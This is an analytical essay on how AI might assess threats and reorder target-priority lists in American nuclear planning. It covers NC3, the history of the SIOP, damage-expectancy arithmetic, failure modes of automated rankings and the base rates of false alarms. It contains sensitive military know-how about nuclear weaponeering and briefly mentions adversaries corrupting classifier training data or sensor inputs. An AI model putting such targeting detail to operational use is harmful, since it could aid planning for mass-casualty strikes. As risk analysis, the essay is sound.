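# AI and Changing Target Lists in Nuclear Planning: How Automated Threat Assessment Could Affect Escalation

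## What is adaptive nuclear targeting, and how much of it uses AI today?

Adaptive nuclear targeting means updating and reranking the targets in a nuclear war plan as new intelligence arrives, instead of keeping to a plan fixed in advance. The United States has worked towards it since the early 1990s, when the end of the Cold War was removing targets from the American plan faster than planners could rewrite it. Planners also expected more of the remaining enemy weapons to be mobile. For three decades they relied on databases, planning programs and large staffs. Since 2024, American commanders have talked publicly about adding artificial intelligence, and outside analysts have begun to describe systems that would continuously assess threats and reorder the target list.

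Nuclear war plans are secret. In *Planning for the Unthinkable*, a survey for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) reconstruct American practice from declassified documents, official guidance and public statements. They warn that very little is public about the strike plans or the methods and assumptions behind them. Claims about AI in those plans call for even more caution.

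### The system around the decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the people, procedures and equipment that warn of attack, plan nuclear strikes, support decision-making and carry orders to the forces. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, a primer for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), cite estimates of more than 200 American systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Most also serve conventional operations. This overlap makes it harder to tell how far AI has spread into NC3, because software bought for conventional war can end up there without anyone announcing a nuclear project. It also creates a risk of inadvertent escalation, in which steps make a conflict more dangerous by affecting the opponent in ways nobody intended. An attack on a shared satellite or command post, for instance,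 may look to its owner like the start of an attack on nuclear forces.

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Everyone else involved advises, plans or carries out orders. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), another FAS study, calls the resulting requirement the "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always be available exactly as the president orders and never without that order. Russia also has a single decision-maker, according to Saltini and colleagues, while India and Pakistan give formal authority to councils led by their prime ministers.

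Warning of an attack comes first from satellites, which detect the heat of a missile launch, and then from radars, which track the missile in flight. Any one sensor can produce a false positive, a report of a threat that does not exist. The United States guards against this with dual phenomenology, which requires two different kinds of sensor to agree before commanders treat an attack as confirmed.

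A president who received such a confirmation could then launch before any warhead had exploded, which strategists call launch on warning. This saves land-based missiles from destruction in their silos, but it means acting on sensor reports alone. Leaders feel less pressure to launch on warning, and can wait, if they are sure of their second-strike capability. This is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Decision time is the interval, in minutes or hours, between receiving a usable assessment and the last moment at which a choice can take effect.

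Software already works at several points in this chain. Saltini and colleagues name the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system, which combines raw sensor feeds and uses algorithms to characterise possible threats. It produces a threat assessment, a judgement of how likely and how serious a hostile action is. Command centres also run programs that lay out options and their consequences for leaders. These are decision-support systems, which sort information or recommend options but leave the decision to a person.

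None of this has to be AI in the current sense. A system can send an alert because a heat signature or a trajectory has crossed a threshold that an engineer set years earlier. "AI" now mostly refers to programs that learn patterns from data, where nobody has written down the rule behind a given output. When officials speak of automation in nuclear command, their public wording often does not make clear which of these they mean.

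### From intelligence to a handful of options

Nuclear plans can target an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons (counterforce), or things that sustain its war effort, such as industries, resources and institutions (countervalue). Kristensen and colleagues consider it too simple to describe countervalue as the bombing of cities, as public debate often does. They also point out that many counterforce targets are in or near cities, so either strategy would kill millions of civilians. The Biden administration's 2024 guidance committed the United States to counterforce and expressly ruled out reliance on countervalue. Counterforce target lists go out of date faster than countervalue lists because some military targets move. A truck-mounted missile launcher, unlike a refinery, may have left by the time anyone acts on a photograph of it.

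Guidance passes through four offices before it becomes a plan. The president sets broad objectives against particular adversaries. The secretary of defence turns these into military objectives and constraints. The Joint Staff assigns forces to the regional and functional commands, and specifies when and why to select each attack option. Strategic Command, the Nebraska headquarters responsible for the nuclear arsenal, then writes the war plan.

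The constraints can conflict with a simple ranking by threat. Declassified guidance from 1974 identified cases in which American forces should avoid attacking the enemy's highest command and the sensors and communications its leaders would need to understand what was happening. Kristensen and colleagues explain that leaders who could still see and communicate might recognize the limited purpose of an American strike and order an end to the fighting. A program that scored targets purely by military importance would probably rank those command posts near the top, so someone has to specify the exemption and the political circumstances in which it lapses.

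Planners also use intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of vulnerability assessments for potential targets. Strategic Command keeps the National Target Base, from which its planners select and cluster targets for individual strike plans. The National Target Base is the closest publicly known equivalent of a target-priority list, a ranked list of possible targets that planners use to match weapons to targets and build strike options. The ranking depends on presidential guidance, which sets the most important kinds of target; the secretary's guidance, which exempts some of them; and physical factors such as hardness or the enemy's capacity to rebuild, which affect how much force each target requires.

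Planners call the matching of weapons to targets "weaponeering". Its central quantity is damage expectancy, the chance that a weapon will detonate in the target area and do the required damage. Kristensen and colleagues give it as the product of four probabilities:

damage expectancy = P(survives until launch) × P(arrives) × P(functions) × P(does the required damage)

The last term depends on the warhead's yield, the height of the explosion, the distance at which the target has an even chance of suffering the specified damage, and the missile's accuracy. Planners express accuracy as the radius of a circle within which at least half the weapons should fall. A computer code sponsored by Strategic Command does the calculation.

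An example with invented numbers shows why mobile targets are hard to plan against. Suppose the four probabilities are 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. Their product is about 0.69. If planners aim a second weapon at the same target, and the two succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to about 0.91. Now suppose the target is a launcher with an even chance of having driven away. The chance of success falls to about 0.35 with one weapon and 0.45 with two, and no number of weapons aimed at the old location can raise it above 0.5. Because extra warheads can make up for unreliable weapons but not for old information, a planner facing many mobile launchers needs newer intelligence and a faster way to get it into the plan.

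The president chooses among a few prepared options, large and small, while the staff keeps the list of individual targets. A change in how targets are ranked would affect the president's choice only by changing which options exist or what they contain.

### From one fixed plan to faster replanning

For most of the Cold War, the strategic plan was a single document, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP. The first version, from 1962, was meant to reconcile the Air Force's and Navy's competing targeting strategies. It included retaliatory and preemptive options against the Soviet Union, China and their allies. Its targets included nuclear forces, airfields, control centres and at least 130 cities. A 1961 Joint Chiefs of Staff report estimated likely casualties in the hundreds of millions. Planners revised the SIOP many times over the next four decades, but according to Kristensen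 and colleagues, the objectives and the categories of military target stayed largely the same.

The arrangement stopped working after 1989. The Warsaw Pact dissolved, the Soviet Union collapsed and arms control shrank the arsenals, eliminating thousands of targets faster than the SIOP's planning process could handle. Strategic Command responded with a "living SIOP" that staff could update continuously.

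U.S. Strategic Command's *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* (1994), a partly declassified paper, shows what adaptive targeting meant in engineering terms. The planning system dated from the 1960s and had grown to roughly 20 million lines of code. Under the redesign, routine changes to the target base would go through a maintenance process, major changes in forces would trigger a revision of the plan, and only new guidance from above would require the full deliberate planning cycle. A stable core of weapon and target assignments would let planners move one target without recalculating everything else. The command also wanted to be able to plan strikes for any region of the world, both in advance and during a crisis. Its planners wrote that arms control would shrink the target base, but that draft estimates showed threats becoming more mobile,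 which would make targeting harder.

The declassified copy is missing parts of the sentences about the speed of the separate processes. The evidence on how long it took to build a more adaptable planning system is better dated, but that is different from how long it takes to change a plan.

The George W. Bush administration made demands for speed public policy in a review it completed in December 2001. In his foreword to the *Nuclear Posture Review Report* (2002), Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued that planning strikes "flexibly and rapidly" would give the United States a significant advantage in managing crises, deterring attack and conducting military operations. The classified text leaked soon afterwards. According to excerpts published by the Acronym Institute, nuclear planning needed more flexibility than in the Cold War, partly because what adversaries valued most might differ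 widely.

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review Implementation Plan* (2003) required the planning process to support "the timely construction of additional options in a crisis or unexpected conflict". Earlier guidance had directed the Air Force to fund a flexible and adaptable strike-planning system by 2007. A study at Strategic Command estimated that a first, limited version could be ready late in the 2005 fiscal year and the complete package by 2012. The package included "automated decision support", so officials wanted to automate part of this work long before the current enthusiasm for AI. The plan also ordered the Joint Staff to examine whether surveillance programmes and experiments in time-critical targeting could help against mobile and relocatable targets.

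In 2003 the government also retired the SIOP. Its replacement, Operations Plan 8044, was the first step from one integrated plan towards a family of smaller ones, with options against regional states such as North Korea and Iran as well as Russia and China. Operations Plan 8010 followed in February 2008, and version 8010-12 took effect in July 2012. Strategic Command has revised it since, including in April 2019. Planners can add or drop targets between these formal editions, which was the purpose of the reforms.

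The current plan also differs in the purpose it gives a strike. Its preamble describes the enemy as a system, in which an attack on key points may leave other parts untouched but unable to function together. Analysts sometimes call this nodal targeting, and Kristensen and colleagues credit it with helping the United States to cut its deployed warheads. But it makes targets harder to rank. If a command post matters because it links two missile bases, its importance changes when one of the bases is gone, so a single new piece of intelligence can change the value of several targets at once. These linked changes are a reason to use computers to keep track, but they would probably also make it hard for a person looking at the new order to see why it had changed.

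By the time of the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the vocabulary of the 1990s had become standard. The review lists "adaptive nuclear planning" as the second of five essential functions of nuclear command and control, between the detection of attacks and the conferences at which leaders decide. The passage does not define the term or mention artificial intelligence. The next paragraph includes "advanced decision support technology" in a list of ways to make NC3 more resilient, without specifying what kind of technology.

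### What is public about AI in this work

The clearest official statement comes from General Anthony Cotton, who was responsible for the nuclear arsenal as head of Strategic Command until 2025. In Senate testimony in March 2025, which Hays reproduces, Cotton described the adoption of AI in the nuclear architecture as still ahead. He said that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to enable and accelerate human decision-making, and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". He also spoke of needing data scientists and computing platforms that could work at several levels of classification, and promised to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a system cannot take a given step until a person approves it.

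DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) reported a joint interview with Admiral Richard Correll, Cotton's successor at Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal, and General Randall Reed, who leads Transportation Command. Reed used the phrase "faster and sooner" about logistics, though the headline could suggest that AI is writing nuclear war plans. His staff use AI to work out how to move aircraft, supplies and people, taking account of weather and sea states, so they can offer Correll transport options sooner. This indirectly speeds up Strategic Command's planning, because Correll can then develop his own scheme of manoeuvre more quickly.

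Correll said that AI was helping his staff to "accelerate decision loops". He was more guarded about strategic nuclear capabilities, saying the command would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used and that people would stay in the loop. DefenseScoop does not quote him on target lists.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes contractors' job listings that its reporter obtained. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to reduce the complexity of command and control at Strategic Command. Lockheed Martin wanted an AI research engineer at the command's Nebraska headquarters to help integrate AI into the nuclear deterrence mission. A company named DEFCON AI wanted someone with deep knowledge of Strategic Command's programmes to help model "strategic capabilities, planning constructs, and operational decision frameworks". Another listing concerned mission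 planning for the Tomahawk, a conventionally armed cruise missile.

The job listings are good evidence that contractors have, or hope to have, funded AI work close to nuclear planning. That is a narrower claim than The New Republic's conclusion that AI is increasingly part of nuclear command and control. The DEFCON AI listing is the most relevant because it mentions planning directly. But a planning simulation is an analysis tool that may never be used on a live plan, and a job listing doesn't show whether the eventual product will enter service.

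Officers have given figures for AI's effect on conventional targeting. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) report in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Cotton's testimony on AI, the Reed and Correll interview and the job listings contain nothing comparable for nuclear targeting, and none of them describes software that reorders a live nuclear target list. This is only weak evidence that no such system exists, because a government that had one would have good reason not to mention it in an interview.

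The IST primer is the fullest public account of AI in adaptive targeting, but it includes inference as well as documented fact. Saltini and colleagues define adaptive targeting much as planners did in the 1990s, as updating and reprioritising targets when intelligence or conditions change. They say AI could help by merging sensor data, assessing threats and recommending a new order of targets for officers to review. They rank targeting as a secondary use of AI, behind warning and decision support. They judge it "highly likely that integration of cutting-edge AI is already underway" somewhere in American NC3.

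That judgement rests mainly on three pieces of evidence. One is Cotton's testimony, which establishes intent. Another is two agreements between AI companies and the government bodies that look after nuclear warheads. OpenAI arranged for cleared researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia to test its reasoning models, and described the aims as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials. Anthropic undertook classified work with the National Nuclear Security Administration on how its models might increase or reduce nuclear risks. These agreements show that advanced models have entered the nuclear weapons complex, but according to their public descriptions they concern research and safety. The laboratories design and maintain warheads, while Strategic Command plans how they would be used.

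Saltini and colleagues interpret the phrase "adaptive nuclear planning" in the 2022 review as a move towards AI tools that continuously generate and reprioritise strike options. This is the weakest step in the argument, because the phrase was in official use by 1994, when it meant staff officers with better planning software, and it meant something similar in the 2003 plan. We would therefore expect it to reappear in 2022 whether or not anyone had AI in mind.

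The primer can also make adaptive targeting sound as if it is already in service. In one passage, the authors write in the present tense, without citing a source, that "the system automatically adjusts the target priority list" when it detects changes. Elsewhere they acknowledge that much of NC3 is classified, that they have "connected the dots" from open literature, and that they wrote the primer to prepare participants for a scenario exercise. Their examples of AI-assisted targeting already in use come from Ukraine and Israel, where the weapons are conventional. The primer is best treated as an informed design sketch of what such a system would do.

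### Russia and China

Evidence about other countries' targeting is thinner. For Russia and China, Kristensen and colleagues rely on declassified Western intelligence, published doctrine, officials' statements and deductions from the forces each country has built. Soviet strategic planners aimed mainly at fixed counterforce targets such as launch sites, storage depots and control centres. Plans for theatres such as Central Europe covered troop units and other battlefield targets. Kristensen and colleagues think basic Russian targeting has probably changed little since. If they are right, Russia's strategic target list may need reranking less often than the American one, although this conclusion extrapolates a long way from Cold War evidence.

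Russia and the United States both run large NC3 networks from the Cold War and have to replace ageing parts without ever switching the whole network off. Saltini and colleagues observe that China has a much simpler system and little old hardware to work around, so it could introduce current technology quickly. This does not show whether Chinese planners have used AI in any part of preparing target lists.

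## How would software assess threats and reorder a target list?

Saltini and colleagues sketch a design for adaptive targeting in the IST primer, dividing it into parts that run from a target database to reassessment after a strike. For several of these parts they cite Hruby and Miller's 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear-Weapon Systems*. Hruby and Miller wrote that most of the uses they described were hypothetical, and thought AI target selection just before a launch was imaginable only "over the longer term". The primer has little on how each part could fail, so the best guide to most of the weak points is how similar software behaves in other settings.

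### From sensor data to a new ranking

The process starts with a database of possible targets. Satellite images locate fixed sites, while drones, ground sensors and other reconnaissance search for mobile ones. Software combines the new reports with historical records into an inventory of locations and supporting intelligence.

A target list entry can be wrong because the site has changed since anyone last checked it, even if nothing in the record looks unusual. Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, relays a Bloomberg investigation of an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed at least 123 children. Bloomberg found that the Pentagon had used outdated data, along with satellite images and the Maven AI system. The strike was conventional, and an outdated record is not in itself an AI error. But software that reranked targets every few minutes would keep ranking the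 outdated entry, and a recent time stamp on the list could make the entry look more current than it was.

The next part merges data from different sensors, grouping detections that it judges to come from the same object into a track. Mishra and Reiner (2025) describe a working example from missile warning in another IST primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*. The North American Aerospace Defense Command's Pathfinder program combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors that used to be in separate systems. Merging can remove false alarms, because a real object should usually appear on more than one sensor. It can also add errors if the software joins two objects into one track or treats two reports from the same source as independent.

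A "dynamic analysis engine" then uses the merged picture and the commander's objectives to rank targets by threat level, strategic importance and current position. It can compare a new target with those already waiting, or suggest assigning a target to a different delivery platform. Threat level is an estimate, and strategic importance is a judgement somebody entered earlier. If political guidance changes and nobody updates the settings, the engine will keep ranking targets by the old objectives.

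Saltini and colleagues describe the next step, the automatic adjustment of the list, in a single sentence. They don't specify how large a troop movement or an alteration to a site must be before the software changes the list, or whether officers can still see the old order. The list will keep changing because of noise in the data if the threshold is too low, and will lag behind events if it is too high.

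The primer applies the two-sensor rule, known as dual phenomenology, to warnings of attack but mentions no such rule for changes to the target list. As the primer describes the process, a report from a single source could reorder the list.

### After the list has changed

Officers see the new list through a secure interface, together with the data behind each ranking. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to recommend changes and perhaps to prepare "technical firing solutions". Officers then approve, amend or reject these before execution. The errors they can catch depend on what the interface shows. They can check the evidence for a target that has risen to the top, but they may not notice a target that has dropped off the screen, or a report that the software discarded during merging.

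Once commanders have made a decision, military networks carry the targeting data to the forces. The primer's example is CANES, the shared computing platform aboard American ships and submarines, which can route an update from a satellite link to the relevant onboard systems. Crews no longer have to transfer the data by hand, which saves time and avoids copying mistakes but also removes a chance for someone to notice something odd in the data. If an update reaches some units but not others, the units will be working from different versions.

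After a strike, satellites, aircraft and ground sensors collect evidence of its effects. Intelligence analysts review the evidence, which also goes back into the targeting engine. This damage assessment would probably be the least reliable step in a nuclear war, since the fighting could destroy the sensors and communication links it needs. If data about a site stops arriving, the strike may have destroyed the site, or the sensor watching it may have failed. Software that assumed the site was destroyed could drop a target that still existed. If it instead assumed that the sensor had failed, it could recommend a second strike on a destroyed target.

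### What review before execution leaves out

In the primer, the list changes as soon as the system detects something new, and the new order becomes the working list without requiring anyone's approval. Officers approve the change before execution, so the human in the loop controls whether anyone acts on the list.

There is a reasonable case for letting software reorder the list without sign-off on each change. A new ranking harms nobody until someone acts on it, and officers can reverse it. If every change needed a signature, the list might be hours old by the time a commander needed it.

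But other people and programs may use the list well before execution. Planners could build options from it. Commanders could assign more sensors to the highest-ranked targets, so a target that had risen by mistake would get more surveillance. That could raise confidence in its location and push it higher still. Officers reviewing a proposed strike would approve only that strike, though a ranking no one had approved might already have determined which options existed.

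Late review also means that the officer needs a reason to undo a change that has already taken effect, rather than a reason to approve it beforehand.

The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* points out that in nuclear command, keeping a human "in the loop" has historically covered more than the launch decision. People also verified and analysed the information that the systems supplied, and dealt with technical problems. A government could keep a person at the point of execution and still lose much of this earlier checking.

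Designers could have the software hold any change near the top of the target list until an officer accepted it, and make other changes automatically. They could also require two independent sources for a change near the top, as American warning systems do for an alert. Both rules would delay only the changes most likely to affect a plan.

### Rules, classifiers and language models

The ranking depends on a threat assessment, which software can produce in several ways. The oldest uses if-then rules that people have written. A rule might set the threat at a site to "high" if two kinds of activity occur there within an hour. The same input always gives the same output, and an officer can trace a result to the rule that produced it. According to Mishra and Reiner, security planners have historically preferred systems with transparent, predictable and verifiable reasoning.

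Rules can fail badly in situations their writers did not foresee, which Hruby and Miller call "brittle failure". Under the invented rule above, activities 61 minutes apart would not count. The people who write the rules may also build in a mistaken belief about the adversary, which the program will then apply every time.

Developers train a classifier on correctly labeled images or sensor readings, and it learns which features go with which label. It usually outputs a probability, such as a 0.7 chance that activity at a site is preparation for an attack. It can handle combinations of features that nobody wrote a rule for, but it needs many examples, and no one has a record of nuclear missile attacks to train it on. Hruby and Miller expect developers to fill such gaps with simulated data. The classifier would then be reliable only to the extent that the simulation resembled a real attack.

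An adversary could corrupt the training data, or slightly alter what a sensor records so that the classifier mislabels it. If the classifier is a neural network, an officer who doubts its 0.7 also has little to check, because engineers can read the numbers inside the network but may be unable to establish why training produced them.

A language model could read intelligence reports and diplomatic messages, then write a summary with a threat rating. Mishra and Reiner write that language processing could do such work in nuclear command and often does, though they name no system in service. A language model can use evidence that doesn't fit into a table, and it gives officers reasons they can read, although these may not be what produced the rating. Its summary may also drop the word "unconfirmed", or make three reports that repeat one source look like three confirmations.

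The software's output can also vary when its inputs stay the same. In *QUIVER*, Nilayam and Nayak (2026) repeatedly ran a business assistant made of linked language-model steps on the same inputs, with settings meant to keep the results constant. The output of at least one step differed in 92.4% of the pairs of runs they compared, and the assistant made different choices about what to do next in 12.9% of the pairs.

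Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considered even the most advanced language models too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Models have since become much more capable, which probably makes them less brittle but does not make their workings easier to inspect.

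A real system might well combine these methods. A classifier could score the images, a language model could summarise the reports, and fixed rules could turn the results into a number for the ranking.

### A ranking with three targets

Saltini and colleagues give no formula for ranking targets. A simple one based on their three criteria would be:

score = importance × estimated threat × confidence in location

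The formula and all the numbers in this example are invented. Importance runs from 0 to 10, and the other two factors run from 0 to 1. After one new report of activity moving from target A to target C, the software lowers the threat estimate for A and raises it for C.

| Target | Importance | Confidence in location | Threat before report | Score before | Threat after report | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
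| A | 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.60 | 0.3 | 2.16 |
| B | 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.88 | 0.6 | 2.88 |
| C | 9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 3.15 |

One report has changed the order from A, B, C to C, B, A, although nothing about B has changed. If the report is correct, the system has done what its designers wanted, but if it is false, the least urgent of the three targets is now at the top.

The new order is also more sensitive to errors in the estimates. Before the report, B would have deserved first place only if the true value of one of A's factors was more than 20% below the estimate. After the report, C leads B by so little that an error of about 9% in one of C's factors would put B first. If the true threat from C is 0.45 instead of 0.50, a difference few analysts could defend, its score falls to 2.84 and B should come first. C's score also falls to 2.84 if the true values of its threat and location confidence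 are both 5% below the estimates, though neither error alone would change the order.

When a score is the product of several estimates, an error in a source they share compounds. If one misread image inflates both the threat and the location confidence by a fifth, the score rises by 44%.

The ranking also depends on the formula. If planners put importance on a scale from 0 to 1 and added the three factors instead of multiplying them, C would still come first after the report, but A and B would tie. Multiplying by location confidence also moves a dangerous target down the list when sensors lose track of it. That may suit a list of what to strike, but a list of where to look should move that target up.

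Public rankings of AI models show similar instability, and outsiders can recalculate them. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a ranking based on six tests. The top model changed in 38% of trials when the researchers drew the test weights at random, and in 12% when they kept the weights close to equal. Two of the tests carried much the same information, so the ranking in effect counted it twice. Removing one of them dropped the leading model to fourth place. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that a model's position can depend on a handful of judgements.

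However, the top group in *BenchScope* was more stable than the winner. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten after the researchers removed the redundant test. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) accordingly treats whether the winner stays the same and whether the top group stays the same as separate questions. For targets, the boundary of the group may matter more. If an option covers the 20 highest-ranked targets, swapping the 20th and 21st changes what the strike would hit, while swapping the first and second does not.

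A designer could have the software warn officers when two targets rank very close together. *Local Stability of Rankings* (2026) offers a way to measure how small a plausible change in one item's data could be and still move that item significantly in the ranking. The method doesn't require knowing how the ranking program works. An interface could use it to flag that C's lead over B is smaller than the uncertainty in C's threat estimate. This warning would not help with a large error, such as a false report that puts a target far ahead.

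### One assessment behind three displays

Saltini and colleagues describe warning, decision support and targeting as a continuous cycle. In their example, sensors detect a missile launch, decision-support software calculates its trajectory and likely impact, and targeting software reprioritises targets and response options. The benefit is that everyone uses the same information. But if the software wrongly classifies a harmless event as an attack, the warning display shows an attack, the supposed attacker's sites move up the target list, and the recommended options change to match.

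A leader might take the agreement between these outputs as confirmation, even though all three repeat one assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three teams assess a threat separately and each is wrong one time in ten. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand, whereas three outputs based on one team's assessment will all be wrong one time in ten.

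Dual phenomenology offers less protection if data from both sensors pass through the same program before anyone sees them, because a fault in that program can affect both sets of data. Hruby and Miller also warn that algorithms could misjudge whether an adversary's actions are linked or independent. Keeping some assessments separate would make shared errors less likely, but staff would have to resolve disagreements between those assessments during a crisis.

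### Errors passed between linked models

Errors can also grow as they pass from one model to the next. Shanahan argues that even a seemingly minor error could have disproportionate effects when several AI models operate across connected systems. The error could start outside nuclear systems, in an image-recognition model used for conventional operations or a language model that helped with a routine mission analysis. The model's output might then shape a broader assessment that reaches nuclear planners, sometimes without any note that AI was involved. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options.

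Hruby and Miller had already warned that wrong analysis could pass from conventional tools into NC3. They quoted General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said in 2020 that NC3 and the military's new command network for conventional forces would each have "to inform" the other.

Whether a small error grows depends on what each model does with the error it receives. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives a formula for the most that can accumulate along a chain:

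error after a stage ≤ new error at that stage + magnification × error received

Suppose each of three stages adds an error of up to 0.02 and doubles any error it receives. The total error can reach 0.02 after the first stage, 0.06 after the second and 0.14 after the third. If each stage instead halves the error it receives, the total after three stages is at most 0.035. The formula assumes a limit on how much each stage can magnify an error. Ranking has no such limit, because an arbitrarily small change in a score can swap two targets that are nearly tied.

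Nilayam and Nayak measured magnification in civilian systems by comparing how much the outputs of linked steps changed. In one business assistant, changes in an early planning step grew about ninefold on average by the step that reordered search results. The step that wrote the answer then reduced changes in that order to about a third of their size.

In another assistant, the researchers changed the instructions for rewording users' questions. Near the point where the assistant's behaviour changed, the difference between outputs grew during the search for information, then almost disappeared in the planner's output. But one category in the planner's output had changed, which made the assistant follow a different path. A monitor that looked only for large changes would have missed this. The experiments measured differences between outputs, which are not always errors, in systems unrelated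 to weapons. They support Shanahan's claim that small changes can grow, but don't show how fast they would grow in NC3. Shanahan gives no rate either, and writes that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command enterprise in a real crisis.

Other civilian evidence suggests that errors carried over from earlier steps are sometimes a minor problem. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, traced errors through two versions of the process used to build the test. Cases with a fault at an earlier step made up about 16% of the final errors in one version and 3% in the other. However, the earlier steps were fairly accurate, so they had few errors to pass on.

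Errors may also fade as new data arrives. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models self-driving vehicles on the assumption that an error spreads at once and then loses influence, because the vehicle acts mainly on its newest data. A target list could correct itself in the same way as long as accurate new reports kept arriving. However, an error from an outdated database entry would persist if nobody checked the entry, and under launch on warning a leader might have to act before any correction arrived.

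## How often would an automated threat assessment be wrong?

No government has published an error rate for software meant to detect a nuclear attack, and developers have no real attack to test it on. But because attacks are so rare, even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms.

### Why most alarms would be false

Imagine a detector that looks each day for signs that an opponent is preparing a nuclear attack. Real preparations take place on 1 day in 100,000. The detector catches 99% of them, and on an ordinary day it has a 0.1% chance of a false positive. All these numbers are invented. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, the detector would raise about 100 false alarms and probably one true one. An alarm would therefore be real about 1% of the time:

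P(real, given an alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

The detector has a 99% chance of raising an alarm if there are preparations. This is easy to confuse with the chance that there are preparations if the detector raises an alarm, which is much lower because there are no preparations on almost all days.

Even an alarm that is right only 1% of the time raises the estimated chance of an attack about a thousandfold. That could justify checking other sources or sending bomber crews to their aircraft, but it falls far short of justifying a launch.

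The base rate, meaning how often real preparations occur, with or without an alarm, also changes with events. In a severe crisis it might be 1 day in 1,000, and the same alarm would then be real about half the time. But in a crisis both sides disperse launchers and recall crews, so defensive activity looks more like preparation for an attack. If that raised the false-positive rate to 1%, an alarm would be real only about 9% of the time. Nobody knows the base rate on a given day, so any probability of attack that a program displayed would be based partly on a guess.

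A target-priority list creates more opportunities for error because the software has to assess every site on it. With 1,000 sites and a daily false-positive rate of 0.1% per site, about one site a day would wrongly appear to be preparing an attack. If the software reordered the list without waiting for approval, that site would move up.

Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence for an alarm, but the detector will then miss more attacks. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green report in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that American officials worry mainly about false positives, while Chinese officials worry more that their sensors will fail to show a disarming attack. A country confident of its second-strike capability can tolerate missing some early signs, but one without that confidence might set its detector to catch 99.9% of preparations and accept false alarms on 1%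 of ordinary days. At the invented base rate, only about one in a thousand of its alarms would be real.

### What a second detector adds

If a second detector of the same quality made errors independently of the first, both would raise a false alarm on the same day only once in a million ordinary days. When a preparation was real, both would detect it about 98% of the time. Over 100,000 days, that gives an average of 0.98 true double alarms and 0.1 false ones, so a double alarm would be real about 91% of the time. However, waiting for both detectors to agree would mean missing 2% of real preparations instead of 1%.

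The improvement from 1% to 91% depends almost entirely on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. The table uses the same invented numbers and changes only how often the second detector repeats the first one's false alarms.

| Chance that the second detector repeats a false alarm | Chance that a double alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (fully independent) | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
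| 50% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% |

If the second detector repeats even one false alarm in ten, most of the benefit is gone.

Dual phenomenology means checking a warning with two different kinds of sensor, because something that causes a false alarm on a heat-sensing satellite will usually not cause one on a radar. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, calls it an important cross-check for ambiguous data. In 1960, a warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which led to a report of a missile attack, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary from the National Security Archive. A heat-sensing satellite would not have picked up the same false signal, because the moon does not give off the heat of a rocket launch.

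AI data fusion could weaken this protection by putting both sensors' data through one program. Even two separate programs could share an error if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. Fusion software might also treat a sensor that shows nothing as faulty and fill the gap with a predicted reading. In each case, the officer would see two confirmations, but the chance that the alarm was real could be much closer to the figure at the bottom of the table than to the one at the top.

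In 1980, the American warning system used some separate calculations as well as separate sensors. Data from satellites and from the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles went directly to four command posts, including that of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD). NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three posts, where duty officers could compare them with a separate calculation based on the direct data. Data from all the other sensors reached those three posts only through NORAD.

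### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Hart and Goldwater also give rare figures on how often the warning system needed human judgement. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor detections and changes to the sensors. They held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate possible threats to North America. They called four threat assessment conferences, which bring in senior figures such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They never called the final kind, which brings in the president. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980.

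None of the 147 possible threats was an attack, as expected from the arithmetic. Not all of them were false alarms in the strict sense, because the system had flagged them for judgement without declaring an attack.

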